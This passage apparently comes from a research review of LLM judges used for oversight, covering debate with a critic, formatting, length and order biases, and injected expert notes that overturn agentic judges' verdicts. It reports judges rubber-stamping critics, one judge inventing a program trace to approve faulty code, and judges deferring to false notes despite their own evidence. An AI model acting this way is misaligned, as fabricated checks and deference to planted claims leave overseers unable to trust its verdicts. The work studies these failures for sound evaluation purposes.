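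So people were easy to persuade in both directions, but the truth had a 24-point advantage. The average accuracy shows neither fact. The advantage could come from better arguments for true claims, or from people who started out right having firmer knowledge than those who started out wrong. We would learn more about how judge models respond to arguments from the same breakdown than from another accuracy figure.

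### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues used a different kind of debate in 2026. A model called the proposer solves a problem and defends its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, reads the solution and says whether it agrees. A weaker judge then decides whether the solution is correct. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic, so it never has to argue for an answer it rejects.

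The experiments used 976 programming problems, whose solutions have to pass hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the model has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer.

Most of the proposed answers were correct, so a judge that approved everything would look fairly accurate. If it approved every answer from Opus 4.6, for example, it would be right 60.8% of the time. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, which gives correct and incorrect answers equal weight. For each of the two classes,

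$$F_1=\frac{2T}{2T+E},$$

where $T$ is the number of answers in that class that the judge labels correctly and $E$ is its total number of errors. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. The judge that always approves gets only 0.378.

In their largest Qwen experiment, about 737 of 1,000 solutions were correct. After consultancy, the judge approved 160 wrong solutions and rejected 35 right ones. That gives an $F_1$ of 0.88 for correct solutions and 0.51 for incorrect ones, which average to a macro-F1 of about 0.70. After debate, the judge approved 87 wrong solutions and rejected 34 right ones, and macro-F1 rose to 0.83. Accuracy rose less, from about 80% to 88%, because macro-F1 gives extra weight to the smaller class, the incorrect solutions, where nearly all of the improvement occurred.

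The table gives error rates, rounded to whole percentages, and the gain in macro-F1 from debate over consultancy.

| Debaters and judge | Judge, answer only | Critic | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate | Macro-F1 gain (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 24% | 9% | 19% | 8% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 37% | 22% | 30% | 19% | +15.7 |
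| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 22% | 11% | 20% | 12% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 17% | 20% | 18% | 17% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 25% | 24% | 24% | 22% | −0.2 |

Debate helped the first three judges but not the last two. For those two, the data rule out a gain of more than about 3 to 5 points. The Qwen3.5-35B judge gained about half as much when given a plainer prompt.

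Whether debate helped seems to depend on the critic's error rate. In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic made far fewer errors than a judge that saw only the answer. In the other two, it was no better or barely better, so the judge had little to gain by listening. In all five pairings, the model was better at checking solutions than at producing them. That advantage therefore can't explain why debate helped in only three, though Elasky and colleagues first considered it as a simpler explanation.

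Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, debate reduced the share of cases in which the judge approved a wrong answer by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy, while the rate at which it rejected right answers changed little. In the two programming pairings that Elasky and colleagues checked, however, adding a second consultant made no clear difference to the Qwen3.5-35B judge and made the Qwen3-4B judge worse.

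Further exchange between proposer and critic added almost nothing. In the successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether it read the whole debate or only the solution and the critic's opening. Kenton and colleagues had also found in 2024 that extra rounds didn't help. The benefit came from an independent second opinion, and the results don't fit well with the idea that two opponents gradually expose each other's mistakes, at least for models that haven't trained for debate.

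In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June update, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) respond to a reader's objection that macro-F1 favours judges that approve and reject in more balanced proportions, so debate could look better just because judges approve less often. They calculate that the difference in approval rates alone would account for about one point of debate's fourteen-point gain on the main Qwen programming test. Balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on correct and on incorrect answers, also rose by 14.3 points, so the choice of metric can't explain most of the gain.

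The reader also called the protocol a scaffolded grader and said that oversight research should test adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues accept that their protocol isn't adversarial. Because the critic is free to agree, it resembles a second examiner, and the experiment can't show how the judge would cope with a skilled opponent whose only aim was to win.

### Checking a claim or accepting testimony

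A more accurate critic helps only if the judge uses what the critic writes. Elasky and colleagues think this means checking the critic's objection instead of summarising it as testimony.

One problem that illustrates checking asks for a tree of $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to $s$. A star, with one root and $n-1$ leaves, has the smallest possible total, which is $3+1+1=5$ for three nodes. The proposed program rejected only totals smaller than $n$, so it tried to build a three-node tree with a total of 3. Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge checked the examples in the problem and a trivial case, found no errors and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the minimum for a star, the judge recalculated it, traced the three-node case, which neither debater had tried, and rejected the program.

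In the contrasting example, a program printed 4 for an input of 0 when it should have printed 1. The critic identified that input but got the program's output wrong. The gpt-oss-20B judge produced a table in which the program printed 1 because of a special rule for 0 that did not exist. The judge dismissed the critic's objection and approved the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

Elasky and colleagues present this as a judge summarising testimony, but it looks more like a failed check. The judge claimed to have run the disputed case itself and made up the result, rather than deferring to the critic. In their June update, they add that the weaker judges make elementary arithmetic mistakes when they do verify. A developer who looks only for signs of checking in the written reasons could easily count such a verdict as careful.

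To see how often judges checked, the researchers had Claude Opus read transcripts and label what the judge had done. They counted tracing the code, building a counterexample or rederiving the puzzle's rule as verification. The three judges that benefited from debate verified in at least 78% of their correct verdicts in every format. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate was 82% after consultancy but only 31% after debate. For Qwen3-4B, it fell from 67% to 53%. No person checked the labels, so the large drop for gpt-oss-20B is more trustworthy than any exact rate.

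The drop may have had several causes. When a proposer and a critic agree, the judge has some reason not to work through the problem itself. Reading two speakers' arguments may also leave a small model less able to work through it.

It is less clear whether checking explains which judges gained from debate. The gpt-oss-20B judge made fewer errors after debates than its critic (16.9% against 20.3%), so it must have been right more often than wrong when it overruled the critic. The Qwen3.5-35B judge, which supposedly checked nearly everything, made slightly more errors than its critic. Gemini 3 Flash and Opus 4.5 beat their critics by only one and three puzzles. Overall, the judges that gained from debate ended up about as accurate as their critics, as they would have if they had copied the critics' verdicts without reading the reasons.

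Results with a larger judge point to the same conclusion. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.805 after consultancy, but only from 0.833 to 0.837 after debate. If the verdict depends on how well the judge weighs the arguments, a better judge should score higher on the same debates. The critic's ability seems to have limited the score instead.

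The June update goes further and calls the judges' behaviour "likely just rubber stamping". The evidence is their recall, the share of cases of a given kind that a judge labels correctly. For the Qwen3.5-35B judge, recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. This is in tension with the May paper's claim that debate helps judges that check, because Qwen3.5-35B was one of its main examples of such a judge.

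The judges probably did some checking of their own rather than just rubber-stamping the critic's opinion, though they gave it a great deal of weight. A judge that always copied the critic would have a recall of 1 when the critic was right and 0 when it was wrong, but this judge still caught nearly half of the cases that its critic got wrong. Some of the gap in recall also comes from difficulty, since problems the critic gets wrong tend to be hard for the judge too. The judge and critic belong to the same model family in every pairing, so they may also share blind spots.

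Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Their two conditions are that the critic classifies answers better than the judge and that the judge checks the critic's claims. Three pairings met both conditions and the other two met neither, so the experiment can't show that both are needed.

Checking the arguments doesn't always make a judge more accurate. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that having judges reason step by step before answering made no difference or reduced accuracy. They suggested that a weak judge's own reasoning might lead it to disregard better reasoning from the debaters. A judge that can't trace a program reliably may do better to trust a competent critic. But if training rewards the critic for winning, the judge's trust gives it no incentive to stay honest.

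One could separate the two conditions by keeping the critic's conclusion fixed and changing its reasons. For a wrong program, the critic would always object, but would give a valid counterexample, an invalid one, or no reason. If the judge rejects the program equally often in all three cases, it is following the conclusion. If it rejects the program more often after the valid counterexample, the difference is an effect of argument strength. Repeating the test with correct programs would show how easily false objections mislead the judge.

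### Mathematics and unreliable answer keys

The June update adds 700 to 750 mathematics problems for each of three pairings. These are the macro-F1 scores.

| Debaters and judge | Answer only | Answer and critic's opening | Full consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
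| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count debate as helpful for the first two pairings because it beats full consultancy. But in all three pairings, the judge did much worse when it read the proposer's defense of its answer than when it saw the answer alone. For gpt-oss-20B, debate only brought the judge back to its answer-only performance. A developer using gpt-oss-20B or Qwen3-4B to grade mathematics would have done as well or better by leaving out the arguments.

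Qwen3.5-35B shows a real gain of about 5 points over the answer alone. The choice of measure matters most for its gain over consultancy, which is 15.5 points on one measure, 6.3 points in balanced accuracy and 2.5 points in ordinary accuracy.

In mathematics, a correct verdict is also weak evidence of whether the judge noticed a bad argument. Elasky and colleagues left mathematics out of their May experiments partly for this reason. In one pilot debate, the proposer had to find the largest possible value of a ratio. The proposer asserted without proof that a certain straight-line sequence was the best choice, and the critic accepted this and checked the arithmetic. The final number was right, so a judge that approved the solution would be scored as accurate even if it hadn't noticed that the proof was missing.

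Debate can appear to make a judge less accurate when the official answers are unreliable. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako ran debates on BigCodeBench, a set of Python programming tasks. With debate, the judge approved 90% of the programs that failed the tests, compared with 30% when it saw only the program. The researchers later traced this gap to faults in the benchmark, and their automated review flagged problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks.

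One task was to write a program that produces a series covering a range of dates, including both ends. The range from 1 to 10 January has ten days, but the test expected nine. Both debaters wrote programs that produced ten, and the judge accepted them. Both programs failed the tests, so the judge was marked wrong for following the better argument.

Elasky and colleagues also blame critics who truthfully report that a program will fail a faulty test. Such critics would lead a judge to reject more programs, so they can't explain why the judge approved so many, but cases like the one with the dates can. Rerunning the debates on the corrected tasks would show how much of the 60-point difference came from judges accepting good arguments that the answer key contradicted, and how much came from judges accepting bad arguments.

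## How length, formatting, order and authority cues move verdicts

A judge can reach good verdicts without weighing the arguments, either by counting quotes or by favouring long, neatly formatted answers with references, since such answers are often better. To isolate the effect of one of these surface features, researchers change it and try to keep everything else the same.

### Isolating one feature

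One method gives the judge two answers of equal quality. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used it on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B while comparing remedies for bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote pairs of answers to fifty questions. The two answers in a pair had the same content but differed in one feature, so an unbiased judge would declare a tie. The surface effect is then

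$$b = P(\text{judge picks the answer with the feature}) - P(\text{judge picks the other answer}).$$

If a judge picks the formatted answer in 30 of 50 pairs and the plain one in 10, and declares a tie in the other 10, $b$ is $0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$.

A feature that breaks ties may still be too weak to outweigh a real difference in quality. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, test for this with a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench. They took pairs of answers that people had already ranked. For features of the writing, Gemini 2.0 Flash then removed or weakened the feature in the better answer and added it to the worse one. The sensitivity rate is the share of correct verdicts that the change turns into wrong ones:

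$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\text{number of verdicts right before and wrong after}}{\text{number of verdicts right before}}.$$

A judge that gets 400 of the original pairs right and then fails on 80 of them has a rate of 20%.

The benchmark covers twelve types of bias. Seven concern the writing: length, references, attractive formatting, confident tone, flattery of the user, emotional tone and specific-looking detail. Two come from text around the answers: a claim that most people prefer one of them, and wording that makes the second look like a correction of the first. The other three are the order of the answers, mentions of the writer's gender and mentions of the writer's race. Ye and colleagues had listed failure to notice a fallacy as a bias, but Zhou and colleagues leave it out. They call it an error because the judge has misjudged the answer's quality without being influenced by anything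 irrelevant.

### Formatting

Markdown marks headings, lists and bold text with symbols such as asterisks. Soumik's judges compared each Markdown answer with a plain-prose version of the same content, in both orders. The table gives the effects of Markdown and length. Positive numbers mean that the judge preferred Markdown or the longer answer.

| Judge | Markdown, all topics | Markdown, mathematics and reasoning | Markdown, creative writing | Longer answer |
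|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.40 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.45 | −0.04 |

Formatting had the largest effect on four of the judges, but Llama's preference for longer answers was slightly stronger than its response to formatting. Soumik's conclusion that formatting has the largest effect on every judge therefore does not hold for Llama.

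Preferring Markdown isn't necessarily a mistake, because headings and lists can make an answer easier to follow. The basic prompt asked for little more than a verdict with reasons, so a judge was free to consider readability.

To see whether readers shared the preference, two people, one of them Soumik, chose the version they would rather read and use in 30 of the pairs. They picked Markdown 57% of the time, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 83% for Claude Sonnet 4, 73% for Llama and 53% for GPT-4o.

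These percentages understate Llama's preference. It chose plain prose in only 3% of the pairs and seems to have declared a tie whenever it chose neither version, whereas the two people always chose one. The surface effects on these pairs are +0.70 for Llama, +0.14 for the people and +0.13 for GPT-4o.

Two readers who agreed on only 53% of the pairs can't represent readers in general, and the 57% figure has a margin of error of about 13 points. That margin is still too small to explain the gap for Claude and the two Gemini models. The comparison also favored Markdown, because the human readers saw rendered headings and bold type while a language model receives the symbols.

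The results by topic are more favourable to the judges. Claude always chose Markdown for mathematics but had no preference in creative writing, where GPT-4o preferred prose. A judge that favoured Markdown regardless of content would probably choose it for every topic. Soumik suggests that judges may be responding to a real advantage of structure in technical answers. But each topic has only 20 verdicts per judge, and the human results aren't divided by topic, so we can't tell whether readers also want more structure in mathematics than in creative writing.

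The two versions must also have the same content, which automatic rewriting doesn't guarantee. *VoirDire* (2026) notes that a frequently reused set of GPT-4 rewrites, meant to add formatting or references, can also rephrase or expand the answers. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a much smaller change, a single bullet point in front of an otherwise identical answer. Even then, the measured preference depended on the answer's length, so a style effect measured on one-line answers may not apply to essays.

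### Length

The effect of length is harder to isolate because extra words usually add content. Soumik's short answers averaged 64 words, and the expanded versions averaged 178. The expansions were supposed to elaborate without adding facts. In another 25 pairs, the judges compared a complete answer of about 485 words with the same answer cut to roughly 40% of its length.

All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. A judge that always picked the longer text would do the same, so this result is informative only alongside the results for the expanded answers. Llama and the Gemini models tended to prefer the longer text in both tests. GPT-4o and Claude preferred it only when the shorter text was missing content, which suggests they were responding more to content than to length. Claude's score of −0.12 is weak evidence that it favors shorter answers, because the difference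 is six verdicts out of fifty.

Soumik describes the expansions as mostly filler, but nobody checked whether human readers agreed. An explanation can become clearer without new facts, for instance by spelling out why a step follows. Some of the judges' preference for expanded answers may therefore be legitimate.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) describes a more careful check. Six computer science students assessed 500 pairs in which a model had changed an answer's length or emotional tone. Three students rated each pair on whether the altered answer kept the facts and was as good as the original. The references in the same experiments were bracketed markers inserted into otherwise unchanged prose, so there was no rewriting to check.

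Another way to separate length from quality is to vary both. *One Bias After Another* (2026) does this with school-level mathematics problems to test reward models, which are trained to give an answer a single score. One model based on DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model, chose the correct solution 84% of the time when it was the verbose one and 50% when it was the concise one. AllenAI-Llama-8B did better when the correct solution was concise, choosing it 81% of the time, compared with 56% when it was verbose.

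Averaged over the two conditions, these models are about equally accurate, at 67% and 69%, but they make opposite mistakes. A test that didn't control length wouldn't show this difference. Four of the five reward models did better when the correct solution was concise, so it isn't safe to assume that a judge favours longer answers.

### Order

Order is one of the oldest known problems with judge models, and it is the easiest feature to isolate because swapping two answers leaves both unchanged. In 2024, Ye and colleagues found that ChatGPT kept its choice after a swap in only 57% of pairs, although it gave the same verdict 91% of the time when they repeated the comparison without swapping. For GPT-4-Turbo, the figures were 82% and 86%, so order had little effect beyond the model's ordinary inconsistency. For four of the six models, a statement about which answer most people preferred changed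 a larger share of verdicts than swapping the order did.

Soumik reports order effects of at most 0.04 for all five judges and calls position bias negligible in current models. But that measurement used two identical answers. A judge can return a tie by detecting that the texts match, which isn't possible when two answers differ but are similar in quality.

Soumik also swapped the order of real answers from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with human preferences, and recorded a tie whenever the two orders gave different verdicts. The share of ties rose by 8 to 17 percentage points, depending on the judge. Some of these reversals may have been ordinary inconsistency, but they show that the result for identical answers doesn't hold for real pairs of answers.

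*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured order effects for 21 judges on MT-Bench as the distance between 0.5 and the first answer's share of wins. This ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. If there are no ties, doubling these figures puts them on Soumik's scale. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.125 would then become 0.25, several times the figure from the identical answers. Newer models still varied. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.038, while GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both exceeded a target limit of 0.05.

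Order effects can also cancel out, leaving an average near zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no overall preference for either position, yet its share of ties in Soumik's swapped comparisons rose by about 10 points. It may have favoured the first answer in some pairs and the second in others.

The preferred position can also differ between judges and tasks. *BayesJudge* (2026) compared summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order in 908 cases. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. GPT-4o mini also leaned strongly towards the second summary, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. That count alone doesn't rule out that the first answers were better, but the contrast is a reason to test a judge for order effects on the task it will be used for.

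Order matters most when two answers are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). The statistical model of a pairwise verdict predicts this even if the judge's preference for a position is constant. With an order term of 0.3 and equally strong arguments, moving a text out of the preferred position lowers its chance of winning from 57% to 43%. If the text is ahead by 3 units, the same move lowers its chance only from 96% to 94%.

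Formatting seems to affect verdicts more than order does, on average, for most of the larger judges Soumik tested. Order can still decide many verdicts for small judges and in close comparisons.

### When the worse answer is better presented

JudgeBiasBench shows how often these features outweigh a difference in quality. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts lost for six of its eighteen judges. The last two columns give accuracy before and after the changes, calculated from how many verdicts switched in each direction.

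| Judge | Length | Formatting | References | Order | All twelve types | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 3.1 | 9.6 | 10.2 | 83.9 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 10.6 | 7.9 | 11.8 | 83.4 | 78.5 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 5.6 | 9.1 | 12.3 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 28.2 | 52.8 | 35.2 | 69.1 | 47.6 |
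| Auto-J-13B | 73.8 | 61.9 | 42.4 | 15.5 | 38.5 | 65.6 | 44.5 |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 51.2 | 53.2 | 62.5 | 30.8 | 42.4 | 66.1 | 46.1 |

Prometheus-7B-V2.0 did worst overall, followed by Auto-J-13B and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Prometheus lost 68% of its correct verdicts when the worse answer sounded more confident. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, but it still lost more than a fifth of its correct verdicts when the worse answer had better formatting.

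Prometheus and Auto-J were trained specifically to evaluate text, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that this kind of training encourages judges to rely on superficial patterns. The models' size and age are alternative explanations. Selene-1-Mini, another specialised judge, has 8 billion parameters and lost 23.9% of its correct verdicts, which is between the losses of the general-purpose Qwen3-8B (22.2%) and Qwen2.5-7B (26.9%).

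Judges with similar accuracy on ordinary pairs can differ in how sensitive they are to changes in those pairs. Two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B were both right about 83% of the time before the changes. One then lost 11.4% of its correct verdicts and the other lost 23.3%.

The sensitivity rate overstates the damage to the better judges because it leaves out wrong verdicts that become right. The changes turned 384 of Claude's correct verdicts wrong and 291 of its wrong verdicts correct, so its accuracy fell by only about two points. Many of the changed verdicts may have been ordinary inconsistency. Inconsistency is much harder to accept as an explanation for Prometheus, which lost 1,251 correct verdicts and gained 352. Zhou and colleagues could have separated inconsistency from bias by also repeating the unaltered comparisons, as Ye and colleagues did.

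Other parts of the design may understate the bias. After the rewriting, Zhou and colleagues kept a pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the original human ranking. This filter left 304 of the 500 formatting pairs. Soumik found that Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly prefers Markdown, so the filter may have removed pairs in which formatting misled the model. Those pairs might have misled other judges too. The order test moves the better answer from first place to second, so it detects a preference for the first answer but would miss a preference for the second, such as the one Claude Haiku 4.5 showed with summaries.

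### An expert's opinion and a judge that can check it

Unlike bold type, references and expert opinions can be evidence, even for a reader who can't check them. The references in these tests are invented, so a judge that accepts them has trusted a source that doesn't exist. The stronger judges in JudgeBiasBench seldom changed a correct verdict because of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 3.1% of its correct verdicts when references were added, but 19.5% when the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer. The two tests used different sets of pairs, and Zhou and colleagues had filtered only the set used for the reference test, so the true difference may be smaller.

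*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a claimed expert opinion sways judges that assess the work of AI agents and can query databases, open files, run code or search the web. The judges were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each judge assessed about 980 pieces of work from five datasets three times, and the study used the majority verdict. Each then repeated the process with a note claiming that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict.

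In one case, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. The judge checked the database and answered "yes", the agent had succeeded, with a confidence of 0.99. Given a note saying that an expert had found a failure, the judge again confirmed that all 200 records were there, but wrote that it deferred to the expert and answered "no" with a confidence of 0.70. Its implied confidence in success therefore fell from 0.99 to 0.30.

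Some drop in the judge's confidence would have been reasonable, because the note was not obviously false. But the judge's odds that the agent had succeeded fell from 99 to 1 down to 3 to 7. By Bayes' rule, that would be right only if such a note were 231 times as likely after a failure as after a success. If experts wrote such notes after 95% of failures and 5% of successes, the note would be only 19 times as likely after a failure, and the judge should still have been about 84% confident that the agent had succeeded.

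Across all judges and datasets, the note overturned 730 of 2,876 correct verdicts, or about 25%. The rate for a single judge on a single dataset ranged from 3% (Sonnet 4.6 on software repairs with tests) to 77% (Qwen3-235B on one set of database tasks, based on only 47 correct verdicts).

| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy without notes | With only misleading notes | With notes against every verdict |
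|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 65% | 76.3% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 33% | 74.7% | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 46% | 72.1% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 42% | 70.5% | 50.5% | 62.8% |

Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without notes but the least accurate when every note was misleading, so its ability to assess the work evidently did not stop it from deferring to the notes.

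All four judges changed their verdicts more often when they had been wrong than when they had been right. The evidence they gathered may have helped them resist false notes. But judges also tend to be wrong on difficult cases, where they may be less sure and easier to persuade in either direction. A panel of three models examined the corrected verdicts and attributed about a third of them to a useful check that the judge had skipped.

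The panel also compared the overturned verdicts with the original ones. It found that in 67% of these cases for Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for Opus 4.7, the judge investigated much as before and reached the right conclusion, but then adopted the expert's verdict. In the others, the judge made up support for the note or stopped investigating too early. Opus 4.7 was one of the panel's models and broke its ties, so it was partly classifying its own failures. Still, the database case matches the pattern Zahraei and colleagues found with bare assertions, in which the judge identified the relevant fact but gave it too little weight.

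The two Claude models deferred more often when they had investigated longer, while the other two deferred less often. Brown and colleagues take this as a sign that asking a judge to investigate harder won't fix the problem. But the correlations are weak, and difficult cases take longer to investigate, so this pattern doesn't show that extra investigation made the Claude models more deferential.

The size of the effect depended on what the note claimed. A hesitant remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned 8% of correct verdicts. In a separate experiment, Sonnet 4.6 had to identify the kinds of error in a piece of failed work. When a note stated that the listed errors were present, the judge marked 46% to 65% of those it had previously left unmarked, depending on the wording. When the note was a request to check for the same errors, it marked 22% to 24%. A note that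 mentioned a source but made no claim had about the same effect as an irrelevant note of equal length.

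## How the stated purpose of the task changes what judges weigh

A prompt can change a verdict just by stating what the judging is for. Unlike an expert's note, it doesn't need to make a claim about the text to do this. Judges could be given the same essay and asked how enjoyable it is, whether its reasoning is sound, whether its conclusion is true, or how many readers it would persuade.

These purposes call for different weights. A judge checking quality should consider how well the reasons support the conclusion, whether or not it agrees with that conclusion. A judge looking for the truth should also use what it already knows. A judge predicting persuasiveness has to consider polish and the readers' beliefs, which may differ from its own. Someone who asks which essay is more enjoyable may care mostly about style. Suttle and Lillis draw one of these distinctions when they contrast a court,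 which has to settle the legal question, with a debate judge, who assesses the competing arguments.

A change in the task's stated purpose can justify a different verdict, unlike a switch between positive and negative versions of the same question. If argument strength affects the verdict less when the judge is asked about enjoyment instead of quality, the judge may be answering the new question correctly.

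### Why the judge is reading

The stated purpose might also change how carefully a judge reads. According to the elaboration likelihood model, people rely on simple cues by default because doing so takes less effort (*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, 2026). A person reading an essay for pleasure might therefore miss a flaw that they would catch if they were checking the essay. The theory also holds that opinions formed through careful thought last longer and are harder to change (*Persuasive Teachable Agent for Intergenerational Learning*, 2016).

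It is unclear whether any of this applies to judge models. People save effort by skimming, but a language model processes its whole prompt whatever the purpose. The purpose may still affect how much reasoning it writes. No published experiment seems to have compared judge models told to read for enjoyment with judge models told to check quality.

Such an experiment should end every prompt with the same question, which is how well the reasons support the conclusion. Half of the prompts could first ask the judge to find something pleasant to read on a train, and the other half to check essays before publication. If the strength effect were smaller with the train prompts, the purpose would have changed how the judge assessed the reasons. If the effect shrank only when the final question was also about enjoyment, the judge would merely have applied a different criterion.

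The purpose might also just make the judge more or less generous, like the third prompt in the earlier worked example. When a judge accepts or rejects a single argument, the earlier model of pairwise verdicts becomes

$$P(\text{accept}) = \sigma\big(b_q\,\text{strength} + b_s\,\text{surface} + b_p\,\text{prior} + c\big),$$

where $c$ is the judge's readiness to accept anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge accepts strong arguments 73% of the time and weak ones 50%. If a new purpose lowers $c$ by 1, the rates become 50% and 27%. The judge is now harder to persuade, but its odds of accepting a strong argument are still 2.7 times its odds of accepting a weak one. If the purpose instead halves $b_q$, the rates become 62% and 50%, and the ratio falls to 1.6.

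### Accuracy or party loyalty

Pate and colleagues came closest to testing purpose directly. One of the human studies they repeated with models was by Bolsen, Druckman and Cook (2014), who had Americans read about a 2007 energy law. The researchers told some participants they would have to justify their party affiliation later, which was meant to encourage party loyalty. They asked others to justify their opinions, to encourage accuracy, and gave the rest no purpose. The loyalty instruction moved people towards their party's position, while the accuracy instruction made no difference.

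Seven models gave enough answers for a comparison. For each condition, Pate and colleagues checked whether the model's support rose, fell or did not change significantly relative to the control, and whether people's support had done the same. Mixtral 8x7B matched the human result in 10 of 14 comparisons, GPT-4o mini in 9 and Qwen2.5-7B in 5. In a second study, about fracking and carbon nanotubes, none of the models with enough answers showed a statistically significant correlation with the human pattern.

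Pate and colleagues suggest that motivational cues don't affect the models. Their comparison doesn't support this, because a model could respond strongly to a stated purpose but differently from people. Loyalty is also an odd purpose to give a model with no assigned party. And since the accuracy instruction had no effect on people in the energy study, a model unaffected by it would have matched the human result.

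In the energy study, how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave no answer varied significantly with the stated purpose. A developer who discards missing answers could mistake a change in which answers remain for a change in the model's judgment.

We can't tell from these experiments whether an accuracy purpose increases the effect of argument strength. The two studies with explicit accuracy instructions didn't vary argument strength. The study of oil drilling and the DREAM Act did, but it manipulated party polarisation rather than the purpose of the task. A simple next step would be to add the accuracy instruction to that study's strong and weak arguments.

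### Naming the criterion

Changing the criterion is a more direct way to tell a judge what to weigh. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) tested how much increasingly detailed instructions help judges. Their eight datasets contained summaries, conversations, stories and solutions to problems, which people had rated on 34 criteria in total. In a generic prompt, they asked judges only to rate the quality of a response from 1 to 5. A second prompt added the name of a criterion, such as "Logicality", and a third also defined the criterion and described what deserved each score.

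For the six judges that received all three prompts, the correlation with human ratings averaged 0.30 with the generic prompt, 0.34 with the named criterion and 0.36 with the full description. GPT-4-Turbo's correlation rose from 0.414 to 0.468 when the prompt named the criterion, but only to 0.469 with the full description. Llama 3 8B gained more from the description, rising from 0.256 to 0.294 with the name and 0.352 with the description. Phi-3 Medium did best with the name alone. The other three judges were GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Mistral. All six are now old models.

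Murugadoss and colleagues conclude that detailed instructions help only a little. That is right on average, but the gains were larger on the dataset most relevant to argument strength, which contains step-by-step solutions to reasoning problems and ratings of faults such as missing steps. The average correlation there rose from 0.294 with the generic prompt to 0.392 with the full description. On one set of stories, it rose from 0.193 to 0.340. In that set, "logicality" meant that a story obeyed common sense, which a judge might not guess from the word alone.

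They also measured each response's perplexity, which is low when the wording is predictable to a model, without prompting for a judgment. On criteria about writing quality, perplexity had a correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, compared with 0.44 for the judges' scores. A judge could therefore agree with people about writing quality largely because good writing resembles the text it was trained on. On the reasoning problems, perplexity had a correlation of only 0.159, much lower than any of the prompts.

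A higher correlation with human ratings could still come from a single general impression, as could Llama-3.3-70B's judgments of logic, rhetoric and dialectic. A stricter test would have the judge score every story for logic and again for surprise, then check whether each set of scores followed human ratings of the same quality more closely than human ratings of the other. Judges may fail this test even with explicit instructions, since prior beliefs still affected their scores in Zahraei and colleagues' experiments when they were told to rate rhetoric alone.

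### One's own mind or someone else's

A prompt can also ask whether an argument persuades the judge or whether it would persuade someone else. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* compares the two questions using ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and mark the replies that changed their minds. The researchers paired each of 3,016 successful replies with one unsuccessful reply to the same post.

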